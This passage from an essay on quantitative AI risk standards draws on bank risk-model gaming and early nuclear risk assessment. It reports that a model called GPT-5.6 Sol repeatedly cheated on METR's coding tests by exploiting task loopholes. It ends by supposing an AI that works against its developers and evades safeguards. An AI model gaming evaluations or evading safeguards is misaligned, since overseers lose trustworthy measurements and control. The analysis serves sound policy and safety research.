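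A standard could close most of this loophole by fixing the baseline. Every developer would report harm relative to a world without AI, or to the models available on a set date. Developers could also report a comparison with competitors, but only as a second figure.

### One test and three scores

Scoring rules can change a result greatly even when the evaluator isn't trying to game it. In June 2026, METR reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

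Sol repeatedly cheated by breaking a task's rules or exploiting loopholes in it. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised it to over 270 hours. R&D World reports that discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

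A time horizon measures capability, not risk, but the choice of rule changed Sol's by a factor of about 24, and that choice would affect any risk model that used the horizon as an input. If experts had said that AI becomes much more useful to criminals at a horizon of 40 hours, Sol would be either well short of that point or far past it, depending on the rule.

A developer that wanted Sol to look safe could report the 11.3-hour figure and correctly say that it came from METR's normal method. That method makes sense for judging whether a model does the work people ask of it, but it is less suitable for estimating misuse, because skill at finding loopholes could help criminals who might use the model for hacking. METR avoided the problem by publishing all three figures.

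### What banks did with their own risk models

Nobody knows how AI developers would behave under a graded standard, because no such standard exists. The best evidence about companies that report their own risks to a regulator comes from banking.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Banks usually prefer to hold less of it. Under Basel I, the first international rules, a bank needed the same amount of capital for a loan to a sound company as for an equal loan to a weak one. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. Safer loans needed less capital, so a bank could also reduce the capital it needed by reporting that a risky loan was safe.

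Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether banks did this by studying how Germany phased in the rules. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 applied to use their own models. These banks switched one portfolio of loans at a time, as supervisors approved each model, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital requirement for some loans but not others. Behn and colleagues could also compare two banks that had lent to the same company when only one of them stood to gain from a low estimate.

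Banks reported a lower chance of default for the same company in the same year when a lower estimate reduced their capital requirement. For loans where the estimate affected the requirement, the average estimate was 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% defaulted, depending on the year. For loans where it didn't, the average estimate was 2.6% and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted, so the same group of banks was fairly accurate and slightly pessimistic when it had nothing to gain from low estimates.

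The banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, 8.9% on average compared with 7.7%, which suggests that they knew about the risk and weren't making innocent mistakes. They might instead have charged more because they had less competition for these loans. To test this, Behn and colleagues used the fact that lowering an estimate saves more capital on some loans than on others. Banks underreported risk most where doing so saved the most capital. They also underreported more when they could estimate the size of their losses as well as the chance of default. These figures come from a draft, but Behn and colleagues (2022) also conclude in the published version that banks systematically underreported risk.

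Banks behaved similarly when reporting their risk of trading losses. Each bank estimates a daily loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100, and regulators count how often it does. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 497 quarterly reports by large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A bank with accurate estimates should exceed them about 0.63 times a quarter. The average over the whole period was close to that, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

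Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter because the crisis had surprised all of them. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its estimate an average of 1.17 more times in the next quarter. Banks underreported most when they were short of capital and when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed good estimates. The equivalent for AI might be a developer that is running out of money, or one whose competitor is about to release a better model.

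A bank that exceeds its estimate five times in a year faces closer scrutiny and usually has to hold more capital. Begley and colleagues also found that banks just past that threshold exceeded their estimates almost five times as often in the next quarter as banks just short of it. The quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change suddenly at the fifth mistake. Begley and colleagues argue that the incentive changes, because a bank past the threshold has already incurred much of the penalty. A developer that had just lost a good grade might similarly feel that further failures would do it little more harm.

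The penalty was also fairly mild. The rules set a bank's capital for trading at three times its estimated loss over ten days, and raised the multiplier to as much as four if the bank's losses exceeded its daily estimate too often. A bank that honestly reported an estimated loss of $100 million would need $300 million of capital. If it reported $80 million instead, it would need only $240 million. If markets stayed calm, regulators might never find out. Even if they did and raised its multiplier to four, it would need $320 million, only $20 million more than if it had reported honestly.

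*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) gives a more direct test by comparing banks' risk estimates for loans they had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than other banks did for the same loan. In an earlier draft, Plosser and Santos found that the gap in the estimated chance of default was up to one percentage point across a whole portfolio. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, so they seem to have been less informative as well as too low.

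Banks could report lower risk without breaking any rules. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on the modelling choices that regulators leave to banks, such as how many years of past prices a model uses. These choices systematically affected the reported risk, and banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods.

If a standard leaves the method to the analysts, as the nuclear one does, a developer could choose a method that gives a low risk estimate. A reasonable compromise would be to let each developer choose its method but require it to keep that method for several releases. A developer that switched methods would have to assess its previous AI system by both, so that readers could see how much of any improvement came from the change of method.

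### How far the lesson carries over to AI

Supervisors had to certify each model before a German bank could use it to set capital. The bank also had to have used the model in its own business for at least three years, and had to check it every year against actual defaults. Behn and colleagues found the bias in models that had met all these requirements.

Later rules still let banks use their own models, but with more restrictions. Credit Benchmark, a company that sells credit data, explains that a bank's models can now lower its required capital only so far below what the standard method would require. An AI regulator could set a similar floor. A developer with a highly graded estimate might be allowed to replace some safeguards, but could never go below a fixed minimum, whatever the estimate.

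Gaming would be much harder to detect in AI. Researchers caught the banks because companies default every year. Behn and colleagues had more than 66,000 lending relationships for 2008 alone, enough to detect a bias of less than a factor of two. SaferAI's range for ransomware damage to small businesses is so wide that a developer could shift such an estimate by a factor of ten without contradicting any data. For catastrophes, there may never be any outcomes to compare with the estimates.

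On the other hand, the incentive was unusually strong in banking, because a lower estimate automatically reduced the capital requirement. A graded standard need not reward low estimates in this way. The banks' estimates were fairly accurate for loans where they gained nothing from a low figure, which suggests that companies can assess their own risks reasonably well when they have no reason to understate them. This is a good reason for developers to make and grade estimates for some time before any regulator rewards them for the result. However, a company with nothing to gain may also spend little on the work. The German banks needed good models to run their business, whereas an AI developer can sell its product without estimating the harm it might do.

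### Promises in words can change too

Supporters of quantification can reply that companies also bend or drop commitments that contain no numbers. The clearest recent case is Anthropic, whose safety commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if it could not ensure adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

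Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In the original 2023 version, it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but Collman and colleagues note that a later revision left this out. The 2023 version also allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions because of another developer only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. By October 2024, according to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic could relax them if another developer posed a serious risk because it was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

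Anthropic's argument for this flexibility was that stopping alone may do little to reduce the total risk if a less careful company is about to release an equally dangerous model. Whether that is right in a given case depends on how much risk Anthropic's own model would add, which the policy did not require Anthropic to estimate.

A quantitative standard would almost certainly not have prevented the rewrite, because it would have covered how Anthropic estimated a risk but not what Anthropic did about it. Even if Anthropic had also adopted a numerical limit, it could have raised the limit as easily as it removed the pledge, since both were voluntary. Only a law or a contract that somebody else could enforce would have prevented the rewrite.

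The change also came to light without a standard, because Anthropic published the new policy and journalists wrote about it. But readers could not see how much more risk the company had become willing to take. If Anthropic had previously said that it would pause at an estimated 1% chance of catastrophe, and had then said that it would continue at up to 5% if a competitor was close behind, the public would have had a specific increase to debate.

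The episode therefore only partly supports the case for graded standards. It shows that avoiding numbers does not protect anyone against a company that changes its mind. But people noticed the broken pledge because it was plain. "We will pause" is harder to fudge than a number that depends on forty assumptions. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and assumed a slightly lower success rate for attackers each year, it might never have had to pause, and few people outside the company would have known. Critics can fairly say that a simple rule in words sometimes protects against gaming better than a sophisticated estimate does. Behn and colleagues similarly conclude that simpler rules for banks may work better when regulators cannot easily detect cheating.

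### Which remedies would work against which kinds of gaming

The most obvious fix is to have outsiders review the estimate. This almost completely solves the problem of inflated grades, because the reviewers can award the grade themselves, as they do in nuclear power. It also helps with missing scenarios, and with weak testing if the reviewers can run their own tests. For example, when METR evaluated Sol, it had the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning.

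Reviewers need to be free to publish what they find. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR still published an unflattering result, so there is no sign that the approval requirement distorted its conclusions. But a standard should let companies remove secrets from a report without letting them veto its findings.

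The German experience shows that reviewers can miss gaming. A reviewer who checked the hospital estimate line by line might accept each of the four choices, since each has an excuse, and so approve a figure of $1 million. To guard against this, a standard could require the developer to repeat the calculation with all the disputed choices reversed at once. The result would be $22.5 million, and the reviewer could then ask why the developer had decided every close call in its own favor.

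Registering methods in advance works best against choices that a company makes after seeing the results, such as how to combine experts' estimates or score cheating. It doesn't stop a company from choosing convenient methods at the start. German banks had to decide years ahead the order in which they would switch their portfolios, and they could not pick out individual loans or switch back. These rules prevented one kind of gaming, but the banks still underreported the risk of the loans they had switched.

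A company can also try several methods in private and register the one it likes. The standard would therefore have to require registration before the developer has a working version of the model to test, or let reviewers choose some of the tests. Registered rules can also fail. METR had a rule for handling cheating before it tested Sol, but Sol cheated so much that the rule no longer gave a reliable result. Developers should have to report the result under the registered rule and be free to add other results with an explanation. Jackson and colleagues add that thresholds registered in advance will probably need simpler, more repeatable risk models than exploratory research does.

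Separating advisers from auditors addresses a different problem, that the reviewer may want to please the developer. If a firm earns $2 million a year advising a company on its risk models and $200,000 auditing them, a harsh audit could cost it far more than the audit fee. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought no organization should do both jobs for the same developer. The paper also suggests assigning evaluators at random so that companies can't shop for a lenient one. Illinois could try this when its required audits begin in 2028. However, an independent auditor still can't find a scenario that nobody has thought of or a test result that the company never recorded.

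Comparisons across developers can reveal biased experts and methods chosen for their favorable results. Plosser and Santos could compare banks because several banks had assessed the same borrower. AI developers normally assess only their own models, but a standards body could ask all of them to estimate the risk from one model that anyone can download. If four developers put the added ransomware losses at about $20 million a year and a fifth said $2 million, reviewers would know to examine the fifth developer's method first.

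The fifth developer could avoid this by giving an honest estimate for the shared model and lowering only the estimate for its own. The German banks did something similar when they gave accurate estimates for loans that didn't affect their capital. Reviewers would have to check that each company used the same method and the same experts for both models. An outside team should also take part, in case all the developers underestimate risk because they want to release their models.

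Whatever combination a regulator chooses, some gaming will escape notice, so the penalty for gaming that is caught has to be large enough to compensate. If a company gains $100 million by releasing a model early and has a one in ten chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. The fine would also have to apply only to deliberate manipulation, not to honest estimates that prove wrong. Otherwise developers would have a reason to avoid recording bad news. Jackson and colleagues recommend legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith.

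Regulators could also introduce rewards gradually, as Germany did. They might offer lighter reviews for well-graded cyberattack estimates in the first year and for biological ones two years later. Outside teams would estimate both risks throughout. If the developers' cyberattack estimates fell relative to the outsiders' as soon as the reward began, while their biological estimates did not, regulators would have evidence of gaming without waiting for a disaster. With only a handful of developers, the evidence would be much weaker than it was for 45 banks and tens of thousands of loans, so only a large shift would stand out.

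## What early nuclear risk assessment shows

Like the banks, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a reason to understate risks, though its reason was political rather than financial. The AEC, which commissioned the first full risk assessment of nuclear plants, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its leaders hoped that a low risk estimate would reassure the public. Critics of quantification cite the trouble that followed, while supporters note that engineers still use the method fifty years later.

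### Why the AEC wanted a number

The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) early attempts to estimate the probability of a major accident had poor results. Its 1957 worst-case study found that an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), the AEC polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. When it updated the study in the mid-1960s, one contractor concluded from limited operating data that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. A second method, which mixed judgment with failure data, gave figures between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. AEC staff thought the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish them.

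Manufacturers produced strange figures too. General Electric estimated that a reactor had less than a one in 400 trillion chance of failing to shut down when it needed to. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called this estimate "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

Hanauer was therefore wary when he met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in March 1972 to discuss a new study. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered. Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision. Hanauer decided to go ahead anyway and accepted that the team might have to learn by trying.

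About 60 people worked on the study for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had succeeded the AEC as regulator, published the final version as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. They judged that their accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way, which would put the probability of a core melt between one in 100,000 and one in 4,000 per year.

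Experience alone could not have supported such a low figure. Commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the formula from the aircraft software example, that implies only that the rate was probably below one in 67 per reactor-year. The team's estimate was 300 times lower than that limit. To reach it, the team also relied on data on pumps, valves and operators, the trees that connected them, and a good deal of judgment.

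The executive summary made the results sound more certain than that. It put the chance that the 100 reactors expected by 1980 would kill 1,000 people at one in a million per year, the same as for meteorites. For someone living near a reactor, it put the chance of dying in an accident there at one in five billion per year. Rasmussen's team wrote that they made no judgment about whether the risk was acceptable, but the comparison with meteorites implied that it was.

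### What the Lewis review found

The summary annoyed Morris Udall, a congressman who oversaw nuclear policy. At his prompting, the NRC set up a review group in July 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more widely. But they found the study's uncertainties "greatly understated".

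Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the core-melt estimate by Rasmussen's team was too high or too low. The team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which pushed the estimate up. It had also dealt poorly with faults that disable several components at once, which probably pushed the estimate down. Lewis and colleagues were sure that the estimate's margin of error, a factor of five, was too small, but they did not offer a replacement.

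One calculation particularly bothered them. A reactor shuts down by inserting control rods into its core, and Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail one time in a trillion. If instead one rod's failure brought down the others one time in 100, all three would fail one time in a million. The team treated these as lower and upper limits and took the geometric mean:

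√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion

The ordinary average of the same two figures is about 500 times higher. Nobody had a good reason to prefer either formula, and the lower limit was absurd because it was based on the assumption that the problem the team was trying to measure did not exist. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They advised analysts to give upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure when data are this thin.

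A real failure provided a better estimate. Operators testing the shutdown system at a German plant had found it not working, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. If monthly testing leaves such a fault undetected for two weeks on average, the system would be unavailable about six of every 100,000 times a reactor needed it (1/659 × 2/52), four to five times the figure from Rasmussen's team. One failure is weak evidence, but it shows how a single well-recorded incident can correct an estimate that theory had barely constrained.

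Rasmussen's team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump switch that many of the 98 lacked, and that switch cut the calculated chance of a meltdown after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten.

Lewis and colleagues had no objection in principle to using experts' guesses. They compared such guesses to racetrack odds, which match the results remarkably well over time because the people setting them have seen many races. Rasmussen's team had asked experts only about individual steps, never about the chance of a core melt itself. The reviewers worried most about guesses at events nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of the steel vessel around the core. Experts who estimate the chance of losing control of an AI similarly lack experience of the event.

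Even the industry agreed that the study was overconfident. EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, argued that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

### Whether rough numbers could rank accidents

If the totals were unreliable, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether it could still use the numbers to compare different kinds of accident. The transcript of its *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978) shows confusion on this point. Commissioner John Ahearne had understood Lewis to mean that the uncertainties ruled out even relative comparisons. The staff member giving the briefing admitted that his colleagues could not agree on what the review group meant, and some seemed to have read their own opinions into its conclusions.

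How reliably uncertain estimates rank two risks depends on how far apart the estimates are. Suppose analysts estimate that small leaks cause a core melt once in 50,000 reactor-years and large pipe breaks once in 2 million, a 40-fold difference. Suppose also that the two estimates are independent and lognormally distributed, each with a 90% range of a factor of five either way. The chance that large breaks are actually the more frequent cause is then about 0.4%. If the analysts were overconfident and the range should be a factor of 30 either way, the chance rises to about 10%, so the ranking is still probably right. But if the two estimates differ only threefold, the chance that the ranking is wrong is 21% even with the factor-of-five range.

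The commissioners compromised in a policy statement of January 18, 1979, which their chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. They withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. NRC staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements if they took the criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Anyone who compared the overall results with other risks had to mention the wide uncertainty. The commissioners also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) where the data were good enough.

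Newspapers and opponents of nuclear power took this as a repudiation. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, broadcast five days later, Lewis disagreed. He thought his review had shown that people knew less about the safety of nuclear power than they had believed, not that it was less safe. Udall thought Rasmussen had tried to "quantify things that aren't quantifiable".

### Three Mile Island

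On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. In the commission's *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA*, Wellock credits the accident with rescuing the study. Official investigators called for more use of risk assessment, and regulators gradually took it up again.

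If American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident, the central estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year implied a 2.5% chance of at least one core melt. At the upper end of the team's range, one in 4,000, the chance was about 12%. The accident is therefore mild evidence that the central estimate was too low, and stronger evidence against EPRI's view that it was far too high.

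The study's insights mattered more than its estimate of total risk, as is usually said, but this is less true of the estimates that made up the total. Engineers already knew that pipes can leak and operators make mistakes, and General Electric had argued in the 1960s that regulators were overlooking small mishaps. Rasmussen's team added evidence about how much these mishaps contributed to the risk compared with the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which regulators had planned for. Ranking them required estimates, though these did not have to be very accurate.

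The study's most practical result concerned check valves, which are supposed to let water flow in only one direction. In one of the two reactors, a problem with these valves was the biggest contributor to the chance of a core melt. By 1978 the industry had dealt with the problem in the affected reactors. A list of possible failures without estimates would have included the valves but would not have shown that they contributed most to the risk.

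One of the study's most important insights was an absolute number, the probability of a meltdown. Before the study, the commissioners had assumed that a meltdown was about a one-in-a-million event. Rasmussen had encouraged this assumption with a rough estimate in May 1973, before his team had done much of the fault-tree work. The draft of August 1974 put the probability at one in 17,000, about 60 times as high. Even if that figure was ten times too high, a meltdown was still about six times as likely as the commissioners had assumed.

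Some of the insights were also wrong. Rasmussen's team had concluded that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced. In the early 1980s, the owners of the Zion and Indian Point plants commissioned their own risk studies, which showed that both hazards were significant (Apostolakis 2014, *Beware of the Assumptions*). Anyone who had trusted the 1975 ranking of risks while discarding the estimate of total risk would have neglected both hazards.

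The ranking also did little good while nobody acted on it. The NRC had the study's findings about small leaks for more than three years before the accident. A standard for risk estimates would not have forced the NRC to change its priorities, although a clearer report might have helped. Lewis and colleagues found that outside experts struggled to review the study because it was so hard to follow.

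### Informing a decision and justifying one

George Apostolakis, a risk analyst who later became a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the standard defense of probabilistic risk assessment. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003), he distinguishes risk-based decisions, which the estimate alone settles, from risk-informed ones, in which officials consider the estimate together with traditional safety rules, such as requirements for backup equipment and wide safety margins. He maintains that responsible organizations never rely on the estimate alone, and that analysts do the work to learn how a system can fail, not "to produce a set of numbers".

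An early risk study of the power units that ran the space shuttle's hydraulics found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the chance of losing the crew or vehicle. Engineers using a traditional method had listed 313 ways the units could fail and marked 106 as critical, but two of the 20 weren't among the 106. As with the check valves, the analysts needed probabilities to produce the shorter list, which let managers concentrate on 20 problems.

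Apostolakis also discusses a case in which an estimate of total risk could be compared with what happened. An early risk assessment put the chance of losing a shuttle between one in 230 and one in 76 per flight, with 90% confidence. By 2003, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. The chance of at least two losses was about 9% at the low end of that range and 44% at the high end, so the estimate had held up fairly well. Some older studies had apparently given figures as low as one in 100,000, at which the chance of at least two losses would have been about one in 1.6 million. Absolute estimates can therefore sometimes be checked, and some methods do much better than others. But according to Apostolakis, NASA made little or no use of either set of numbers and kept its traditional requirements.

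In his experience, industries adopt the method in three phases. At first, their safety experts distrust it. Then they begin to use it to find and fix unknown weaknesses. Much later, they accept its evidence that an existing requirement is unnecessary. American nuclear regulators took from 1975 to 1998 to reach the last phase, when the NRC issued guidance on using risk estimates to change a plant's requirements.

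The order makes sense because mistakes do more harm in the last phase. If analysts overestimate a danger, a plant may buy equipment it doesn't need, but if they underestimate one and the regulator drops a safeguard as a result, people may die. Nuclear history offers decades of precedent for acting on rough estimates in decisions like OpenAI's pause of work on Astra. For decisions like Astra's release, it mostly supports waiting or keeping other safeguards that don't depend on the estimate.

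Apostolakis also thinks nobody should use a risk assessment in a decision until independent experts have reviewed it, a condition that Rasmussen's 1975 study did not meet. The NRC took more care with that study's successor, a set of assessments that it issued as a draft in February 1987. After extensive comments, NRC staff substantially changed both the analysis and the report and issued a second draft in June 1989. The NRC then formed a committee of American and foreign experts to review that draft, and a second group reviewed it separately.

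### What the skeptics still have right

Many opponents of nuclear power never accepted this defense. In an August 2000 report, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that risk assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than they do in practice. Apostolakis concedes some of this. He writes that analysts handle routine maintenance errors reasonably well, but not cases in which a crew makes an accident worse, as the operators did at Three Mile Island. He replies that analysts also leave out crews' ability to improvise brilliantly in emergencies. That may be true, but he has no estimate of how the two omissions compare, so it is still as unclear as it was to Lewis in 1978 whether the assessments overstate or understate the risk.

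Henry Kendall, a physicist who helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists, made a more basic objection on the television program in 1979. He thought that quantifying reactor safety was beyond the engineering science of the day, partly because reactors had not run long enough. He allowed that it might become possible later, so his objection was one of the few that were about timing. Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, similarly questioned in a footnote to the review whether anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

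Decades of operation have only partly tested nuclear risk assessments. In Apostolakis's 2014 figures, American reactors had run for 3,839 reactor-years with one core-damage accident. That implies an average core-damage rate of about one in 3,800 per reactor per year, with a 90% range from one in 71,000 to one in 1,300. Risk assessments for 61 reactors gave an average of about one in 21,000, which is more than five times lower but well inside that range. The operating record therefore can't show whether the assessments are right or several times too optimistic.

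Apostolakis rejects the comparison because the plants have changed. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its requirements, including those for relief valves and operator training, so the plant that had the accident is no longer a fair guide to the others. This is a reasonable argument, but regulators always change something after an accident, so a defender of PRA could make it every time, and no accident could then show the estimates to be wrong.

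Records of near misses can partly make up for the scarcity of data on serious accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' blog post *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 report for the NRC on the years from 1969 to 1979. Its analysts screened 19,400 incident reports, reviewed 529 in detail, and identified 169 events that could have started a serious accident, 52 of them significant. Analysts can use records like these to check how often the early steps of an accident happen, even when no accident follows. AI developers have no comparable records, and building them would take years of mandatory reporting.

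Failures that risk assessments left out remain the skeptics' best evidence. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the NRC began to require plants to consider simultaneous accidents at several reactors on one site. PRA is still defensible as one input among several, because backup equipment and emergency plans protect people from some dangers that nobody modeled. But since the calculated total can omit such dangers, the skeptics are right to reject the claim that a plant is safe because its total risk is below a limit, and Lewis would probably have agreed with them.

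### Twenty-seven years to a standard

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set numerical safety goals before there was an agreed standard for the risk estimates that analysts would compare with them, an order that critics of AI risk thresholds might not expect. The NRC published risk estimates in 1975 and set the goals in 1986. Under the goals, a neighbor's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The goals did not bind individual plants. From 1988, the NRC asked every plant's owner to look for weaknesses particular to that plant, and most did so with a probabilistic risk assessment.

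By 1992 the lack of common rules was causing problems. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety questioned how the staff were using PRA in decisions, so the NRC formed a working group. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC encouraged the use of PRA in all regulatory matters as far as the methods and data allowed, but not as a replacement for traditional safety rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued the first PRA standard in 2002, with the capability categories described earlier. It did not cover fires or earthquakes, which later standards addressed. In 2003 the commissioners adopted a phased approach to PRA quality, under which the NRC would expect more of a plant's assessment as each new standard became available.

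A critic can argue that the standard had to come last. A standard written in 1976 might have included the control-rod formula, or let analysts leave out fires and earthquakes because Rasmussen's team had found them negligible. Engineers also had to compare plants to learn that even two reactors of nearly the same design, on the same site, could have different main risks, as the Indian Point studies showed. A standard that endorsed the generic results of 1975 would have delayed that discovery.

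But much of the delay had little to do with science. The AEC had oversold the study, and the method lost credibility along with the summary. Wellock quotes Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's office of reactor regulation, as saying that the commissioners' decision in 1979 "had a chilling effect on the staff". The length of the delay therefore doesn't show that engineers needed the time.

The Lewis review contains the strongest evidence that at least part of the standard came later than it could have. Lewis and colleagues wanted analysts to identify their guesses, carry uncertainties through to the final result, write so that others could follow the calculation, and submit to proper peer review. None of this required more years of reactor operation. The profession could have turned these demands into a short standard by 1980, and the NRC's staff might have had fewer disputes over PRA in 1992.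 Rules about how to model fires or human error, however, depended on later work.

This history is a single case, and we can't know what would have happened with an earlier standard. It does suggest considering the timing of each requirement separately, since some were ready almost at once and others took decades. It also undermines the use of 27 years as a benchmark for AI, because a critic who wants to wait as long as nuclear engineers did would have to explain which of those years produced knowledge that the standard needed.

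### Where AI differs from a reactor

Rasmussen's team could start from records of how often pumps, valves and switches failed, though the data were often poor. Lewis and colleagues found that the team had derived some distributions from a few data points, and some of the records came from equipment outside nuclear plants. Still, the failure rate of a pump in a chemical works is a fairly good guide to that of a pump in a reactor. Nobody has comparable records for the parts of an AI model, and records of how one model behaved may be a bad guide to how the next will behave.

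In 2003 Apostolakis, the leading defender of nuclear PRA, praised analysts for not rushing to assign failure rates to digital systems on "dubious assumptions". He preferred extensive testing and backup software of a different design. He also thought PRA would not account for a company's safety culture for a very long time, if ever. Competition between AI companies makes that omission more serious, because a company under pressure might ignore its own safeguards. Apostolakis would therefore probably have refused to put a number on several steps in an AI risk model, at least with the methods he knew.

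Reactors also stay the same long enough to study. A plant runs for decades, so its engineers can correct the same risk assessment as they learn more. An AI company may replace its model within months or give it new tools the week after an assessment. Rasmussen's team erred by extending results from two reactors to 98 others that differed in details such as the pump switch. AI analysts face the same problem whenever they apply an estimate for one model to its successor, or an estimate for a chatbot to the same model working as an unsupervised agent.

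Criminals adapt to safeguards, unlike pumps, and this may be the difference that most weakens the nuclear lesson. When engineers fixed the check valves, no other valve began to fail more often as a result. Suppose that 80 of every 100 successful attacks on hospitals begin with a fraudulent email, and that a new safeguard stops all 80. If the attackers switch to other methods and succeed in 60 of those cases, the total falls from 100 to 80, a reduction of 20% rather than the 80% a reactor engineer would have expected. A ranking of the ways attacks begin, the kind of insight that survived from the 1975 study, could be out of date as soon as a developer acted on it.

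The ranking would still be useful if analysts estimated how attackers would respond and revised it often. Cyberattacks at least provide frequent evidence of what attackers do next. The nuclear precedent is closer for accidents, such as an AI agent deleting a hospital's records by mistake, because the causes of accidents don't adapt to safeguards. Loss of control is harder to classify. If an AI system were working against its developers, it might look for ways around a new safeguard as a criminal would, and the comparison with a valve would fail again.
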